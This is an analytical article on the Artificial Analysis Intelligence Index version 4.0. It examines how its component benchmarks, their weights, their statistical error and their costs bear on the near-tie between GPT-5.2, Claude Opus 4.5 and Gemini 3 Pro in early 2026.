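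Neither website is a careful source. Dataconomy gives Claude's GPQA score as "866%", and LLMBase describes AA-LCR, a test of reading long documents, as a measure of code review. But combining their scores with those on the three new tests, using the weights reconstructed earlier, reproduces the totals on the two sites, 50.5 for GPT-5.2 and 49.7 for Claude in April, to within about a tenth of a point. This match also shows that GDPval-AA counted twice as much as τ²-Bench Telecom in the Agents category, since equal weights would have given GPT-5.2 a total of about 52. The total of 50.5 also explains why some launch reports gave 50 and others 51.

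Google's two results are usable but approximate. R&D World collected the developers' own figures for all three models. On GPQA Diamond, OpenAI's figure for GPT-5.2 was 2.1 points higher than Artificial Analysis's. On Humanity's Last Exam, OpenAI's figure was 0.9 points lower than Artificial Analysis's and Anthropic's was 3.2 points lower, perhaps because Artificial Analysis leaves out the questions with images.

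GPQA Diamond and τ²-Bench Telecom were the closest to saturation. Terminal-Bench Hard and SciCode were much harder. Claude failed about half of the tasks on each, and GPT-5.2 scored similarly. Most of the difference between the two models came from IFBench and Humanity's Last Exam, which together gave GPT-5.2 a two-point advantage on the index, more than its overall lead over Claude.

Gemini 3 Pro scored about 37.4 of a possible 64.6 index points on the seven tests together, an estimate made by subtracting its points on the three new tests from its total of 48. GPT-5.2 scored 38.1 and Claude 36.1.

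### τ²-Bench Telecom

In earlier tests of customer service agents, the simulated customer could only talk. Technical support is harder, because the agent often has to guide someone through steps on a phone it can't operate itself. *τ²-Bench* recreates this situation. Barres, Dong and colleagues (2025) developed it at Sierra, a company that builds AI agents for customer service.

The model being tested acts as the support agent and receives a written policy with troubleshooting procedures, and 13 tools for reading and changing the phone company's records. Another language model acts as the customer and has 30 tools for operating a simulated phone, such as one that turns airplane mode on or off.

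Suppose a customer abroad has no mobile data because the phone is in airplane mode and the company has not enabled roaming for the line. The agent can enable roaming in the company's records, but it must also ask the customer what the phone's status bar shows, work out from the reply that airplane mode is on, and ask the customer to turn it off. If the agent stops after enabling roaming, the phone still has no data and the attempt fails.

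Software assembled the cases from 15 groups of small faults like these. Each fault comes with code that creates it, the steps that fix it and a check that the phone or account is in the right state afterward. The software also confirmed that the full list of steps solved each case and that the case stayed unsolved until the last step. This produced 2,285 cases about lost service, mobile data or picture messages, from which Barres and colleagues selected a balanced sample of 114. In some of them, the customer's profile describes someone with little technical knowledge.

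Only the final state counts in these cases. An agent that ignores the policy or confuses the customer can still pass if the phone works at the end. Artificial Analysis allows up to 100 steps per attempt.

The simulated customer is the best-documented weakness. Barres and colleagues found an error rate of 16%, including 6% for critical errors. This was much better than the 40% and 12% for the retail customer in Sierra's previous benchmark, but an agent can still fail because of a customer error. Artificial Analysis uses Alibaba's Qwen3 235B without reasoning as the customer, partly because it can keep using exactly the same version, and the error rate with this model may differ.

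The telecom cases seem sound. *MAD-OPD* (2026), a paper on training language models, reports that Sierra has made more than 75 corrections to the benchmark's airline and retail cases but has not changed the telecom cases since their release. The best score now listed in Artificial Analysis' *τ²-Bench Telecom Benchmark* is 99.1%, or 339 successes in 342 attempts, so at least 113 of the 114 cases must be solvable, and errors by the customer cannot be causing many failures.

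The test quickly became easy. In the original paper, from June 2025, GPT-4.1 solved 34% of the cases and Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 49%. Communication was a large part of the difficulty. When a model controlled the phone as well as the company's records, its success rate was around 20 percentage points higher.

By January, GPT-5.2 had solved 84.8% of the cases in Artificial Analysis's test and 98.7% in OpenAI's own, for which OpenAI had added an instruction to the prompt. This gap would be worth 1.2 index points, nearly as much as GPT-5.2's lead over Claude Opus 4.5. Other differences in the setup, such as the model that acted as the customer, may explain some of the gap.

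A high score on this test is also a weak sign of general ability. GLM-4.7-Flash now scores 98.8%, even though it is a lighter relative of GLM-4.7, which was well behind GPT-5.2 on the index. Labs may have trained their models on similar cases, since Sierra's code is public and can generate many more than the 114 in the test.

Artificial Analysis replaced the test with τ³-Banking, also from Sierra, in which the agent has to find the relevant rules in about 700 policy documents before it changes a customer's account. Some of the 97 tasks require tools that only the documents mention. The new test's grader also had a fault, and sometimes gave the wrong result when an agent ran into trouble and then recovered. Artificial Analysis (2026) adopted an update that fixed this in August. The company has since dropped τ³-Banking from the index too, but still runs it as a separate test.

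### Terminal-Bench Hard

Terminal-Bench Hard gives a model a task and access to a command line, where it types instructions to a computer and reads the output. Stanford University researchers, the Laude Institute and open-source contributors developed the full benchmark. Artificial Analysis uses 44 tasks from the benchmark's hard subset.

Judging by their names, the tasks include installing Windows XP, getting the video game Doom to run on a MIPS processor, modernizing a COBOL program, recovering a password and playing the 1970s text adventure Zork. A few come in pairs, such as two attacks on the same cipher and two versions of the Zork task.

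The model works in a harness called Terminus 2. In each round, called an episode, it looks at the current state of the terminal and plans its next few actions. Each attempt is limited to 100 episodes and two hours. The model can also read at most a million tokens per attempt, which is an average of 10,000 per episode if it uses all 100. Artificial Analysis found that these limits mostly stopped models that were stuck in a loop, and had no consistent effect on scores.

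Each task has its own automatic tests, and a model gets credit for the task only if all of them pass. For example, a model that has to configure a web server might get the server running but still receive no credit because one wrong setting makes a test fail.

The test's main weakness is the computer environments the models work in. Artificial Analysis had to leave out a few hard tasks because they depended on outside software or services that caused problems. Scores have also changed for models that stayed the same. GPT-5.2 was listed at 44.0% on 10 January and at 47.0% on a later page, LLMBase's *GPT-5.2 (xhigh)*, and Claude Opus 4.5 rose from 44% in November to 47% in April. Each gain corresponds to about four more successes in 132 attempts and added half a point to the model's index score. Artificial Analysis may have repaired a task or run the test again, but this is a guess.

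Terminal-Bench Hard was still far from saturated when Artificial Analysis stopped using it. GPT-5.6 Sol has the highest score in Artificial Analysis' *Terminal-Bench Hard Benchmark*, at 65.9%. The newest models are missing from that ranking because the company now uses later versions.

Terminal-Bench 2.1 has 89 tasks and fixes problems in the environments and instructions of the previous version, where some failures had come from faulty environments instead of a lack of ability. Artificial Analysis later switched to Terminal-Bench 4.0, which it introduced as a harder test, with 66 tasks and a limit of 500 steps. The grading software runs in a separate container, an isolated environment that the agent can't reach, so the agent can't pass by tampering with the tests. The developers have already updated the grading software again in version 4.1.

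### SciCode

SciCode tests whether a model can write Python code for scientific research. Its 288 test questions are steps in larger problems from 16 scientific fields. For example, a problem about a physical system might start with a function that calculates a force and end with a full simulation.

For each step, the prompt includes a description of the problem, the code for the earlier steps and the first line of the function the model has to write. It also includes notes by scientists explaining the science behind the step. The model returns a single block of code and may use only the software libraries listed in the prompt. A program then runs the code for up to 300 seconds.

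Artificial Analysis scores each step separately, so a model that solves three steps out of four does better than one that solves none, even though neither finishes the problem. This makes the score more informative, but it may also overstate how useful a model is to a scientist who needs a complete program. If a model got each step right 52% of the time, and the steps were independent, it would complete a four-step problem only about 7% of the time. The real share is probably higher, since a model that gets one step right is more likely to get the next one right.

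The scientists' notes also narrow what the score measures, because they cover which equation applies and how to derive it. SciCode therefore mostly measures how well a model turns a scientific explanation into working code, which is a useful skill but a narrower one than "scientific programming" suggests.

GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 were 2.6 percentage points apart on SciCode, so the test hardly affected their order. Artificial Analysis kept SciCode in the index until version 5.0. The current index instead has Terminal-Bench-Science, in which a model carries out a research workflow in a terminal and has to pass every test. Leading models score between 63% and 71% on it in a comparison by Google DeepMind.

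### AA-LCR

AA-LCR (Long Context Reasoning) is Artificial Analysis's own test of reading. For each of its 100 questions, a model first receives about 100,000 tokens of documents, roughly as much text as a novel. The documents include company reports, legal texts, academic papers, government consultations and survey results.

The model has to combine information from different places. A question about company reports might require figures from several of them and a footnote that changes how one figure should be counted. The model receives all the documents, so it doesn't need to know the facts beforehand. An equality checker grades the answer.

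The test has about three million tokens of unique text, so each collection of documents is used for about three questions on average. A model that misreads one collection can therefore lose several points.

Artificial Analysis later found a more serious fault in its own answers and corrected 16 of the 100 answer keys in version 1.1 of the test. Some of the original answers may have been only incomplete or badly worded, but a model that read the documents correctly could have lost points on any of the 16 questions. Together, those questions were worth one index point, while the difference between GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 on the test was worth less than a tenth of a point. The January results therefore do not show which of the two was better at reading long documents.

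The faulty answers also make it hard to judge how close the test was to saturation. If models had been marked wrong on all 16 questions whatever they answered, the highest possible score would have been 84%, and scores of 73% and 74% would be closer to the maximum than they appear.

AA-LCR has no direct successor in the current index. The most similar test is GDP.pdf, made by the data company Surge AI. It has 100 tasks based on long professional documents, and an answer passes only if it meets every criterion on a list.

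### IFBench

IFBench measures whether a model follows precise instructions about the form of its answer. A typical prompt might ask for a short text that uses a certain word exactly three times, or that starts every sentence with a different letter. The 294 prompts are based on 58 kinds of constraint that code can check.

The Allen Institute for AI, which published the test, chose constraints unlike those that models are usually trained on. A model trained on a list of formatting rules can do well on that list without learning to follow instructions in general.

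Checking responses with code takes little compute, gives consistent results, and avoids the errors a language model can make as a judge. But the code checks only the constraint. If a prompt asks for a product description that contains a word exactly three times, a dull or inaccurate description passes as long as the count is right.

Artificial Analysis also uses the lenient form of grading. The software checks several variations of each reply, for instance without its first or last line, or with asterisks removed. A model can therefore pass even if it writes "Here is your text:" before an otherwise correct reply. This is reasonable if a person will read the reply, but if another program has to process it, the extra line could cause an error that the score doesn't reflect.

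GPT-5.2 scored 17 points higher than Claude Opus 4.5 on this test, although the developers of all three leading models presented them as suited to demanding work. Claude did little better than its predecessor, Claude 4.1 Opus, which scored 55.4% according to LLMBase. Its low score probably reflects how Anthropic trains its models more than their general ability, because Claude matched or nearly matched GPT-5.2 on most of the other tests. The gap gave users who need a text of exactly 200 words good reason to prefer GPT-5.2, but it matters much less to someone who wants sensible help with a vague request.

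IFBench's constraints have been public since 2025, so developers can now train models on them, and the constraints gradually become familiar. Artificial Analysis removed the test from the index in version 4.1 without a direct replacement, but still runs it on new models.

### GPQA Diamond

GPQA Diamond consists of 198 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, taken from a set of 448 that Rein, Hou and colleagues published in 2023. GPQA stands for "Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A". "Google-Proof" means that the questions are meant to be hard even for people who can search the web.

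A question qualified for the Diamond set only if two experts in the field answered it correctly and most of the skilled non-experts who tried it got it wrong. Requiring two correct expert answers removes many questions that are ambiguous or have a wrong official answer, since two experts are unlikely to independently make the same mistake.

It also makes comparisons with humans misleading. Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* gives an accuracy of 65% for experts with PhDs and 34% for non-experts with web access, as if these figures applied to the 198 Diamond questions. They must come from a wider set, because the experts who checked the Diamond questions answered them correctly by definition. A model that scores 90% on GPQA Diamond has therefore not beaten experts by 25 points. A fair comparison would need experts who had no part in choosing the questions.

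The multiple-choice format also limits the test. A model that guesses at random averages 25%, and one that can rule out two wrong options averages 50% without knowing the answer. Real research questions don't come with four options, one of which is certain to be right.

In January, GPQA Diamond had little room left to separate the leading models. GPT-5.2 scored 90.3% and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 86.6%, a difference of about seven questions. GPT-6 Astra has since reached 96.3%, missing only about seven questions in all. At this level, a few faulty questions or memorized answers could decide the order of the best models. Artificial Analysis dropped the test from the index in version 4.2 and did not replace it with another multiple-choice test.

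### Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam is a collection of very hard questions with short, definite answers. The research nonprofit Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI created it because models were scoring over 90% on older tests such as MMLU. The paper *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) presents it as the last academic test of its kind that should be needed.

According to Epoch AI, nearly 1,000 experts from more than 500 institutions wrote the questions, competing for a share of $500,000 in prizes. The subjects include mathematics, medicine and the humanities. The index used only the 2,158 questions without images.

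In Humanity's Last Exam, a model must give an explanation, a final answer and its confidence in that answer as a percentage. Only the answer counts towards the index, which leaves out useful information about the model's confidence. The encyclopedia article *Humanity's Last Exam* reproduces results from Scale AI for May 2026, in which Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest accuracy, 46%, but a calibration error of 51%. Calibration error measures how far a model's stated confidence is from its actual accuracy, so Gemini 3.1 Pro's confidence was a very poor guide to whether its answers were correct.

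#### The filter

The exam's creators kept a question only if the leading models of 2024 failed to answer it correctly. Artificial Analysis lists the models as GPT-4o, o1, o1-mini and o1-preview from OpenAI, Gemini 1.5 Pro from Google and Claude 3.5 Sonnet from Anthropic. It advises against comparing these six directly with other models, because the selection made their scores artificially low.

All three leaders of January 2026 were newer, so this advice doesn't apply to them directly, but the filter may still have affected them slightly. Four of the six models came from OpenAI. If GPT-5.2 shared some of their strengths, the filter would have removed more questions of the kind GPT-5.2 was good at. There is no direct evidence that this happened.

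More importantly, the filter is more likely to keep questions whose official answers are wrong. If a model answers such a question correctly, the software marks the answer wrong, and the question stays in the exam. Suppose experts submit 1,000 questions, and 50 of the official answers are wrong. If the models answer 60% of the 950 sound questions correctly, the filter removes 570 of them and leaves 380, along with nearly all of the 50 faulty ones. The filter therefore raises the share of wrong official answers from 5% to almost 12%.

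Human reviewers can catch some of these errors, but the questions are so specialized that few people can check them.

#### The audit

FutureHouse, a nonprofit that builds AI systems for scientific research, audited the text-only chemistry and biology questions in 2025. It used human experts and an AI system that searches the scientific literature, and estimated that about 30% of the official answers conflicted with published research.

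One question asked which noble gas was the rarest on Earth in 2002, and the official answer was oganesson. Physicists have made only a few atoms of this artificial element, each lasting less than a thousandth of a second. Chemists expect it to be solid at room temperature and more reactive than a noble gas should be. A model that named a naturally occurring gas got no credit, even though there is a good argument for that answer.

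"Humanity's Last Exam" partly confirms the problem. It reports a review in which experts disagreed with about 18% of the answers to a set of questions in biology, chemistry and health. That is lower than FutureHouse's estimate but still high for an exam. The two figures measure slightly different things, since an expert may disagree with an answer that is defensible. The exam's creators said they hoped to revise it continuously, and later launched HLE-Rolling, a version that they update with corrections and new questions.

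The audit covered only chemistry and biology, so its error rate can't be applied to the whole exam. In mathematics, for example, a reviewer can often check an answer by calculation instead of weighing conflicting studies.

In January, errors in the official answers probably had little effect on the order of the leaders. GPT-5.2 answered about 150 more questions correctly than Claude Opus 4.5, and the errors would have had to count against Claude much more often than against GPT-5.2 to produce that gap. The errors matter more as models improve. If 18% of the official answers in a field are wrong, a model that is always right scores only about 82%, and one that scores higher must be reproducing some of the mistakes.

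#### HLE-Diamond

In version 5.0 of the index, Artificial Analysis replaced the exam with HLE-Diamond, a set of 1,000 questions that the authors cleaned and revised with help from researchers in the relevant fields. Half of the questions test reasoning and half test knowledge. The leading models in Google DeepMind's comparison score between 64% and 71%.

These scores are not directly comparable with January's 35% and 28%, because the questions have changed and 272 of them now include an image. Text-only models receive only the text of those questions, but Artificial Analysis still grades them on all 1,000. A model that can't answer any of the 272 without the image can score at most 73%.

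## Whether GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro were really tied

GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 were effectively tied in January 2026. Only about 1.2 points separated them, too little for the index to show which was better. Gemini 3 Pro was about 2.5 points behind GPT-5.2. That gap is probably too large to be explained by chance variation between runs, but a different selection of similar tasks might have closed it. The three models also reached their similar totals in different ways, and their scores were far apart on one well-known test from the same weeks.

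### Where the points came from

The table splits each total into index points, using the weights and scores from the earlier sections. It uses ratings of 1428, 1399 and 1206 for GDPval-AA, and the figures from the later results page for AA-Omniscience. Asterisks mark Google's own results. January's coverage did not include Gemini 3 Pro's separate scores on the last five tests, so the table gives only their combined points, calculated by subtracting its other points from its total of 48.

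| Test | Maximum | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5.2 minus Claude |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval-AA | 16.67 | 7.73 | 7.49 | 5.88 | +0.24 |
| AA-Omniscience | 12.50 | 4.01 | 5.37 | 4.06 | −1.36 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 12.50 | 4.43 | 3.55 | 4.69* | +0.88 |
| GPQA Diamond | 6.25 | 5.64 | 5.41 | 5.74* | +0.23 |
| CritPt | 6.25 | 0.72 | 0.29 | 0.57 | +0.43 |
| Terminal-Bench Hard | 16.67 | 7.33 | 7.33 | – | 0.00 |
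| τ²-Bench Telecom | 8.33 | 7.07 | 7.46 | – | −0.39 |
| SciCode | 8.33 | 4.34 | 4.13 | – | +0.22 |
| AA-LCR | 6.25 | 4.54 | 4.63 | – | −0.08 |
| IFBench | 6.25 | 4.71 | 3.63 | – | +1.09 |
| Last five tests together | 45.83 | 28.0 | 27.2 | about 27 | +0.8 |
| Total | 100 | 50.5 | 49.3 | 48 | +1.2 |

Compared with Claude, GPT-5.2 gained a total of 3.1 index points on six tests and lost 1.8 on three, which left it about 1.3 points ahead. Its gain on IFBench, which tests whether models follow precise instructions about the form of an answer, was almost as large as that lead. Its loss on AA-Omniscience, where Claude gave fewer false answers, was slightly larger than the lead.

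GPT-5.2's lead over Claude came from Scientific Reasoning, where GPT-5.2 scored 43.2 and Claude scored 37.0. That category put GPT-5.2 ahead by 1.5 index points, while Claude was 0.3 points ahead on the rest of the index. Claude was slightly ahead in Agents (59.8 to 59.2) and General (54.5 to 53.1), and GPT-5.2 was slightly ahead in Coding (46.7 to 45.8).

Gemini 3 Pro scored highest in Scientific Reasoning, at about 44, and also answered the most factual questions correctly. It lost 1.85 points to GPT-5.2 on GDPval-AA alone. So despite the similar totals, a laboratory that wanted help with hard science questions would have had good reason to choose a different model from a consultancy that wanted finished slide decks.

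### Why GPT-5.2 rose to 51

The January reports that GPT-5.2 scored 51 probably came from rounding, but its score did rise later, while version 4.0 was still in use. LLMBase gave it as 50.5 on 10 January, and the model database AI Benchmark Model lists it as 51.3.

Two corrections in Artificial Analysis's version history explain the increase almost exactly. The first removed a few unreliable tasks from Terminal-Bench Hard, leaving 44. GPT-5.2's score on that test rose from 44.0% to 47.0%, while its scores on the other six older tests stayed the same.

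Artificial Analysis probably removed three tasks that GPT-5.2 had failed every time. With 44 tasks and three runs, a model makes 132 attempts, and no number of successes out of 132 rounds to GPT-5.2's earlier score of 44.0%. But 62 successes in 141 attempts, from 47 tasks, is 44.0%, and the same 62 successes in 132 attempts is 47.0%, its later score. Claude's score also rose from 44% to 47%, so a repaired test set is a better explanation than a lucky rerun.

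The second correction was to GDPval-AA, where the models' sandboxes had occasionally failed. Artificial Analysis made the test more robust to these failures and updated the ratings, which it normally freezes. GPT-5.2's rating rose from 1428 around the launch to 1462 on the Artificial Analysis leaderboard in March. That increase adds 0.3 index points, and the Terminal-Bench correction adds 0.5. Adding both to 50.5 gives 51.3.

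Claude's GDPval-AA rating hardly changed, so Claude gained only the half point from Terminal-Bench Hard. Dataconomy reported its index score as 49.7 in April, which rounds to 50. GPT-5.2's lead had therefore grown from 1.2 to 1.6 points, although neither model had changed.

### Variation between runs

Artificial Analysis puts the index's 95% confidence interval at less than one point either way, VentureBeat reported. The company estimated this by running the index more than ten times on certain models. It roughly means that a model listed at 50 would average between 49 and 51 if the company repeated the tests many times.

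The margin for a difference between two models is larger, because both scores can be off. If the errors are independent, the margins combine like this:

√(1² + 1²) ≈ 1.4

GPT-5.2's 1.2-point lead over Claude is within that margin. Gemini 3 Pro's total is rounded, so GPT-5.2's lead over it could be anywhere from 2.0 to 3.0 points, but even the low end is outside the margin.

The real margin may be smaller than one point, which is an upper limit. If it were 0.8 points for each model, the margin for the difference between two models would be 1.1 points, and GPT-5.2's lead over Claude would just exceed it. Artificial Analysis also did not say which models it had tested repeatedly, and the scores of a model that reasons at great length may vary more or less than theirs did.

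### The choice of tasks

Repeating a test can't reveal whether its tasks happen to suit one model. Terminal-Bench Hard has only 44 tasks, and a different 44 of the same kind would have given different scores. The standard error measures how much a score typically varies for this reason. For a model that solves a share p of n tasks, it is

SE = √(p × (1 − p) / n)

With p = 0.45 and n = 44, the standard error is 7.5 percentage points. The test has a weight of 16.7%, so this equals 1.25 index points, as large as GPT-5.2's lead over Claude. Removing three tasks during version 4.0 showed the same effect on a small scale, raising both models' totals by half a point.

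The formula assumes that a model either always solves a task or always fails it. If a model instead had an independent 45% chance of solving each task on each run, averaging over three runs would reduce the standard error to 4.3 percentage points. But then Terminal-Bench Hard alone would make the index vary by about 1.4 points either way between runs, more than Artificial Analysis measured for all ten tests together. The models must therefore have been fairly consistent on individual tasks. This consistency makes the index stable when the company repeats it, but it also makes the scores depend heavily on the choice of tasks.

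The same calculation for all ten tests gives a standard error of about 1.4 index points for one model's total. Terminal-Bench Hard accounts for about four fifths of the variance (the square of the standard error), and AA-Omniscience, with its 6,000 questions, adds almost nothing. The 1.4-point estimate is probably a little too high because it ignores the benefit of repeated runs. A 95% margin is about twice the standard error, so each total has a margin of almost three points when used to measure ability at this kind of work in general.

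Comparing two models on the same tasks reduces the problem, because a hard task tends to lower both scores. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), Evan Miller of Anthropic recommends analyzing the difference on each question instead of comparing two averages. The standard error of the difference is then

SE(A − B) = √(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2 × r × SE_A × SE_B)

where r is the correlation between the two models' results on individual questions. It is 1 if they succeed and fail on exactly the same ones, and 0 if their results are unrelated.

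Suppose two models each solve 20 of the 44 tasks, and 16 of those are the same. Their results differ on eight tasks, and the standard error of the difference between their scores is 6.4 percentage points. If their results were independent, it would be 10.6 points.

Miller found correlations of roughly 0.3 to 0.7 between leading models on popular benchmarks. The 95% margin for the difference between two index totals would be about 3.2 points if the correlation was 0.3 on all ten tests, 2.7 if it was 0.5, and 2.1 if it was 0.7. GPT-5.2's lead over Claude is well within all three margins. Its 2.5-point lead over Gemini 3 Pro is within the margins for 0.3 and 0.5 but slightly outside the one for 0.7. An exact answer would require the results for each task, which the published totals don't contain.

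Some of the tests also have fewer independent questions than their totals suggest. SciCode's 288 steps belong to a smaller number of problems, and AA-LCR has several questions about the same documents. Miller recommends grouping such questions when calculating the error, which usually makes the error larger. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova warned in 2025 that the standard formulas tend to understate uncertainty on tests with fewer than a few hundred questions. Eight of the ten tests in version 4.0 have fewer than 300.

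### Changing the weights

The next table recalculates the January totals under other rules. Doubling a category gives it 40% of the weight and each of the others 20%. When a test is left out, the remaining weights grow in proportion. A dash marks a total that can't be calculated without the missing Gemini scores.

| Rule | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version 4.0 | 50.5 | 49.3 | 48 |
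| Agents doubled | 52.3 | 51.4 | – |
| Coding doubled | 49.8 | 48.6 | – |
| General doubled | 51.0 | 50.3 | – |
| Scientific Reasoning doubled | 49.1 | 46.8 | 47.2 |
| Same weight for all ten tests | 54.5 | 52.3 | – |
| Net score for AA-Omniscience | 52.7 | 51.0 | 51.2 |
| Without GDPval-AA | 51.4 | 50.1 | 50.5 |
| Without IFBench | 48.9 | 48.7 | – |
| Weights of version 4.1 | 51.4 | 51.1 | – |

GPT-5.2 stays ahead of Claude in every row. If the other three categories keep equal weights, changing the category weights would put Claude ahead only if Scientific Reasoning counted for less than 6% of the index. Removing any single test also leaves GPT-5.2 ahead, but removing both IFBench and Humanity's Last Exam would put Claude ahead.

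However, GPT-5.2's lead can be very small. The row for version 4.1 applies the weights that Artificial Analysis introduced in June to the January tests, rather than to the upgraded tests that replaced them. By June, the company had dropped IFBench and given more weight to agents. With those weights and the January tests, GPT-5.2 would have led Claude by 0.3 points.

Second place is much less certain. Gemini 3 Pro moves ahead of Claude if Scientific Reasoning counts double, if AA-Omniscience contributes its net score, or if the index leaves out GDPval-AA. All three leads are less than half a point, and Gemini's total is rounded, so Claude could still be ahead. If Agents counts double, Gemini would remain third even with a perfect score on τ²-Bench Telecom. If Coding counts double, Gemini would need about 65% on SciCode to pass Claude, 13 percentage points more than GPT-5.2 scored.

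The choice of tests mattered more than most of these changes in weights. On the previous version, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro both scored 73 and Claude scored 70, according to *OpenAI’s Answer to Gemini 3*, an article from DeepLearning.AI. Replacing three tests and reweighting the rest moved Gemini from joint first to third and narrowed Claude's gap to the leader from three points to about one.

GPT-5.2's first place is therefore fairly robust to changes in the weights, but it could still be due to chance. Most rows in the table reuse the same scores on the same tasks, so if GPT-5.2 was lucky with the tasks in IFBench or CritPt, that luck affects nearly every row.

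### Other rankings from the same weeks

Other measures put the three models in different orders. The table combines results from December 2025 with ratings that Epoch AI calculated later.

| Measure | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, independent runs | 71.8% (high) | 74.4% | 74.2% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 52.9% | 37.6% | 31.1% |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | 153.8 | 149.6 | 153.4 |
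| Vals AI Index | 64.5% | 63.7% | – |
| LiveBench | 73.6 (high) | 75.6 | – |

SWE-bench Verified gives models 500 real software faults to repair. *GPT-5.2 Is Frontier Only For The Frontier* quotes independent results from the benchmark's website, in which Claude repaired one more fault than Gemini and 13 more than GPT-5.2, the Intelligence Index's leader. Chance could explain even the larger gap, and GPT-5.2 ran at high reasoning effort instead of xhigh. Anthropic reported 80.9% for Claude, 6.5 points above the independent result, so the way a lab sets up the test can affect the score more than the choice among these three models does.

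When version 4.0 came out, VentureBeat noted that Gemini 3 still led many leaderboards on LMArena, which ranks models by users' votes. GPT-5.2 was absent from the main text ranking in mid-December and was second to Claude in web development. These votes reflect users' preferences, which depend on style as well as correctness.

ARC-AGI-2 is the one test in the table with a clear winner. It consists of abstract visual puzzles designed so that models can't solve them from memory, and they get two attempts at each. *OpenAI’s Answer to Gemini 3* reports that GPT-5.2 at xhigh solved 52.9%. Vellum, a company that makes software for building AI applications, gives 37.6% for Claude. Google's figure of 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro appears in *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card*, a discussion thread started by virgildotcodes. Gaps of 15 and 22 points are very unlikely to come from the choice of puzzles. If the Intelligence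 Index had included this test with the same weight as GPQA Diamond, GPT-5.2's lead over Claude would have grown by almost a point.

The gap did not last, and by July 2026 Claude Opus 5 had reached 90.4% on the same test, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026).

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) uses a statistical model to combine dozens of benchmarks, accounting for how hard each one is. In Epoch AI's data as of August 2026, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro score almost the same, and Claude scores about four points lower. That gap is roughly as large as the one between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5, which OpenAI had released four months earlier. The confidence intervals are wide and overlap, at 151 to 160 for GPT-5.2 and 147 to 156 for Claude, so the ECI does not settle the order either. But it does place Claude third, as the previous version of the Intelligence Index did.

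Two more rankings were also close. Vals AI, which focuses on finance, law and coding, put GPT-5.2 ahead of Claude by 0.8 points. A dashboard from the Center for AI Safety put Gemini 3 Pro first, with GPT-5.2 ahead of Claude. Each of the three models therefore led the other two on at least one measure.

Averaging several indexes still requires choosing which ones to include and how to weight them. *LLM Benchmark Results* offers two composites built partly from version 4.0. The first is half Intelligence Index and half Vals AI Index. With the scores above, GPT-5.2 would lead Claude by one point. The second adds ARC-AGI-2 with a weight of 14% to 20%, depending on how precise a model's ECI rating is. The ARC-AGI-2 results alone would give GPT-5.2 a lead of two to three points.

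### What the scores cost

The tied models differed in value for money, judging by what they cost to test at the launch. Claude scored 1.3 points higher than Gemini but cost about $520 more, and GPT-5.2 scored 1.2 points higher than Claude but cost another $800. A month later, The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.6 takes the top spot on Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* gave GPT-5.2's cost as $2,304, nearly the same as at the launch.

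GPT-5.2 was expensive because it used 130 million output tokens, most of them presumably reasoning. The Decoder also reports that Claude Opus 4.6 used about 58 million, twice as many as Claude Opus 4.5, so Opus 4.5 used about 29 million. GPT-5.2 therefore produced more than four times as much text as Opus 4.5 to score about one point more. Its lower price of $14 per million output tokens, compared with $25 for Opus 4.5, made up for only part of the difference.

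Dataconomy gives a much higher figure of 72 million output tokens for Claude Opus 4.5. At $25 per million, those tokens alone would have cost $1,800, more than the $1,510 for the whole test run. The figure of 29 million fits that total better, since output would have cost about $725 and the rest would have gone to input, such as the long documents in AA-LCR and the growing history of each agent task.

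The extra text also takes time to generate. At the speeds that AI Benchmark Model and Dataconomy list, a single copy of GPT-5.2 would need about 22 days to generate its 130 million tokens, and Claude about five days for its 29 million. Artificial Analysis can run many questions in parallel, but that doesn't help a person waiting for one answer. Many early users in *GPT-5.2 Is Frontier Only For The Frontier* complained that GPT-5.2 was slow, including some who thought its answers were the best available.

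The new tests also changed the cost ranking. Running the previous version cost $1,294 for GPT-5.2, $1,498 for Claude and $1,201 for Gemini. With version 4.0, GPT-5.2's cost rose by almost 80%, while Claude's hardly changed and Gemini's fell by 18%. Gemini may have done less work on the long office tasks in GDPval-AA, which would fit its low rating there, but this is a guess.

Artificial Analysis ran GPT-5.2 at its highest effort setting, xhigh, so the tied models used very different amounts of computing. Compared with medium effort, xhigh added about 0.4 index points on GDPval-AA but lost 0.8 on AA-Omniscience. Its advantage must therefore come from other tests, most likely the hard science questions. A buyer with ordinary office tasks could probably have used a lower setting with little loss in performance.

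### Whether the leading labs had converged

Some commentators read much more into the result than a close race. TokenRing's *The Great Convergence* (2026), an article distributed through a press feed, said that AI had reached a "frontier plateau". It called the statistical tie the first in the index's history and said it marked a shift from a winner-take-all race to an era of specialized excellence.

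GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro had already tied for first place on the previous version of the index a few weeks earlier. The three companies had released their models within 24 days of each other, and a ranking taken just after three launches is likely to show closer scores than one taken when only one company has a new model.

Scores kept rising after the tie, so the idea of a plateau was wrong. On 5 February, one month after the release of version 4.0, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, which took first place. By the end of May, the best score on the same version had reached 61, according to *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index AI模型智能指数排行榜* on lmlearning.cn, a Chinese ranking site that copies Artificial Analysis's data. The top score had risen by more than ten points in five months, and the mid-version corrections explain less than one of those points.

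The claim that the leaders were about equal was more accurate. At the end of May, the best models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored 61, 60 and 57. The gap between first and third had grown from two points to four, but Google's model was three months old and the other two were newer. Alibaba's Qwen3.7 Max also scored 57, which brought the leading group to four companies.

On Epoch AI's ECI, the gaps between the three companies closed and then opened again. The best models they released in February 2026 are within one point of each other. By mid-June, the best models from OpenAI and Anthropic were at about 161, while Google's best was still at 155. In the autumn, Google DeepMind's comparison on version 5.0 of the Intelligence Index again had the three companies within two points, this time with Google first.

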